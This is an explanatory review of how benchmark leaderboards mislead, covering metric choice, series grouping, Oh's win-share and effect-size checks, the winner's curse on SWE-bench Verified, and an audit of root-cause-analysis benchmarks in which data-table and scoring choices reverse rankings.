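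The effect can be milder. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark with 232,200 test instances, the rankings by absolute and squared error had a correlation of 0.73, and the same model came first in both. On individual instances, though, the two measures agreed on the best model only 54 per cent of the time.

How the data are grouped into series can matter even more. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasts of monthly spending at a marketplace for technical repair work, where they are employed. The company's own method takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods at predicting the market total but 17th at predicting each customer's spending. The total is smooth because the ups and downs of many customers cancel, so almost any method can forecast it. In a typical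 month it moves by 7 per cent of its average level, against 32 per cent for the median customer. In a public set of retail sales, a similar method also ranked first for the total and last for individual series.

### Whether more tasks help

Oh argues that adding tasks does not make a first place more secure. To test this, Oh drew smaller sets of subjects from HELM MMLU and recalculated the checks for the top 20 models. With 7 subjects, 30 per cent of the pairs failed at least one check, compared with 41 per cent with 27 subjects and 39 per cent with all 57.

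This result is what the definitions of the checks would lead one to expect. If A beats B on 55 per cent of all possible datasets, its win share will settle at 55 per cent as datasets accumulate, and it will still fail the check with a thousand of them. The effect size behaves in the same way. The t statistic for the average difference is

t = d × √k

With an effect size d of 0.3, t is 0.8 for 7 datasets and 2.3 for 57. Adding datasets strengthens the evidence that A is better on average, but d stays the same apart from chance, as *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* points out for paired data in general. Similarly, *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) shows that whether deleting a small share of the data can overturn a result depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise, and that this sensitivity does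 not disappear in large samples. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit.

Oh's finding is consistent with the evidence that rankings converge as datasets are added. With unlimited datasets, the order of the averages would be certain, but many of the leads would still be small and uneven. The cause is the interaction between model and dataset. Adding datasets allows a better estimate of this interaction but does not remove it.

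The checks can be easier to pass on a small benchmark. If two models are equally good and their differences follow a bell curve, chance alone gives the apparent leader an effect size above 0.2 in 62 per cent of comparisons on 7 datasets and 14 per cent of those on 57. This probably explains why the share of pairs that failed the effect-size check rose from 9 to 23 per cent as Oh added subjects.

Other weaknesses of a first-place ranking do shrink with more tasks. One is the winner's curse, the overstatement that comes from picking the highest score, as in metric learning. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to estimate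 the overstatement on the full benchmark.

Two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified tied for first place with 79.2 per cent. That score was an estimated 0.9 points too high, and the benchmark could not reliably rank the 13 entries in the top group. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Because the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, halving it would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500. In a check that ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points. The correction does not account for leaked answers or for companies that publish only their best version.

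### An audit of benchmarks for software failures

Large online services often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another. Root-cause analysis is the task of finding which component caused a failure. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran 16 methods on three benchmarks for this task. Each benchmark combines three or four applications or traffic scenarios, which Hu and colleagues call subsystems. The 11 subsystems contain 778 failures in total.

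For each pair of methods, they divided the average lead by its standard deviation across subsystems, which gives Oh's effect size. They set the threshold at 1 instead of 0.2. Of the 15 leads between published methods above that threshold, 14 held on every subsystem. Of the eight below it, six reversed on at least one subsystem.

Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. With three subsystems, a lead more than 1.15 times its standard deviation cannot reverse on any of them, and with four the limit is 1.5 times. Predicting the order of two methods on a new subsystem was harder. Hu and colleagues left out one subsystem at a time, ranked the methods on the others and compared neighbours in the ranking. The higher-ranked method did worse on the missing subsystem in 8 of 36 cases. The dividing line, calculated without that subsystem, did not identify these cases, as four were among the 19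 leads above the line and four were among the 17 others.

A second set of failures from three of the same applications also changed the results. Six of 18 comparisons reversed, five of them involving the method BARO. On one application, BARO's accuracy fell from 85 to 7 per cent. The new data included disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in most cases, whatever the real fault was. The right answer was still among its top three candidates 96 per cent of the time.

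How the software produced the scores mattered as much as the choice of failures. The table shows how many comparisons between published methods changed sign when Hu and colleagues changed one condition. Each comparison is between two methods on one subsystem.

| Condition changed | Comparisons | Changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two supplied data tables the methods read | 12 | 5 |
| A duplicated column heading, removed or left in | 30 | 2 |
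| One random seed instead of an average over three | 21 | 3 |
| Failed runs left out instead of scored as zero | 71 | 1 |
| Partial credit abolished | 12 | 4 |

The benchmark in the first row has two tables, and its program reads one while its documentation matches the other. On one application, the method CIRCA led RCD by 32 points with the documented table but trailed it by 10 points with the table the program reads. The 95 per cent intervals for both differences excluded zero. By contrast, the four changes in the last row were small differences that became exact ties.

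Some failures did not show in the scores. With a newer version of a software library, a method called CausalRCA crashed internally and returned the columns in their original order as its ranking of suspected causes, which the benchmark scored as usual. Hu and colleagues found the fault by checking whether a method's ranking matched the order of the input columns, and anyone running such a benchmark can do the same.

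The published files could be checked for 21 of the 23 root-cause analysis papers examined. None of the 21 sets of files contained the results for every method on every failure in the paper's main comparison, so readers cannot calculate the paired differences.

### Averages, thresholds and wording

One objection to Oh is that users need only the average, which is reasonable if their work resembles the whole benchmark. In the made-up table, a company with equal amounts of all eight kinds of work would make fewer mistakes with A than with B, even though B does better on six of the eight. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, but argues that they do not justify claims of general superiority. A school looking for a chemistry tutor, for example, needs the chemistry result.

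The thresholds can also be questioned because they are conventions. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, Cohen acknowledged that his cut-offs for small, medium and large effects were arbitrary. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, adds that there are no agreed cut-offs for the paired effect size that Oh uses. One way of converting Cohen's cut-offs would put a small effect at 0.14 instead of 0.2.

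Oh replies that the thresholds are lenient and that the results survive changes to them. When the required win share was lowered from 60 to 50 per cent, the share of fragile pairs ranged from 35 to 75 per cent across the leaderboards. Oh writes that this share stays above 50 per cent on all ten leaderboards, but it is 35 per cent on HELM MMLU, so the support is weaker than the text suggests. The change could have no effect on the two leaderboards with eight datasets, since no number of wins out of eight lies between 50 and 60 per cent.

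Oh recommends narrower wording than "state of the art", which researchers use for the best result so far. In 2025 the phrase appeared in the abstracts of 20 per cent of accepted papers at the language conference ACL and 41 per cent at the vision conference CVPR, including papers that use it only for their competitors. Oh suggests phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error", together with the win share and effect size, which authors can calculate from scores they already have.

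Others set a standard for the claim itself. Xu and colleagues want a new leader's margin to exceed the estimated winner's curse. Shchur and colleagues would say a model outperforms every competitor if the 95 per cent interval for its win share against each one lies above 50 per cent. Hu and colleagues prefer to report each average lead with its interval, the number of subsystems won and lost, the worst result, the data table used and how failed runs were treated. For RCD against BARO on one benchmark, this would mean reporting an average lead of 13.5 points with an interval from −4.1 to 30.0, three wins out of four, and a loss of 15.4 points on the high-traffic scenario.

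Oh doubts that new wording is enough, because readers may come to read "ranks first" the way they now read "state of the art". Authors who write cautiously also compete with authors who don't. Oh therefore wants conferences to add the question to their checklists and reviewer guidelines, as medical journals did when they adopted common reporting rules for clinical trials.
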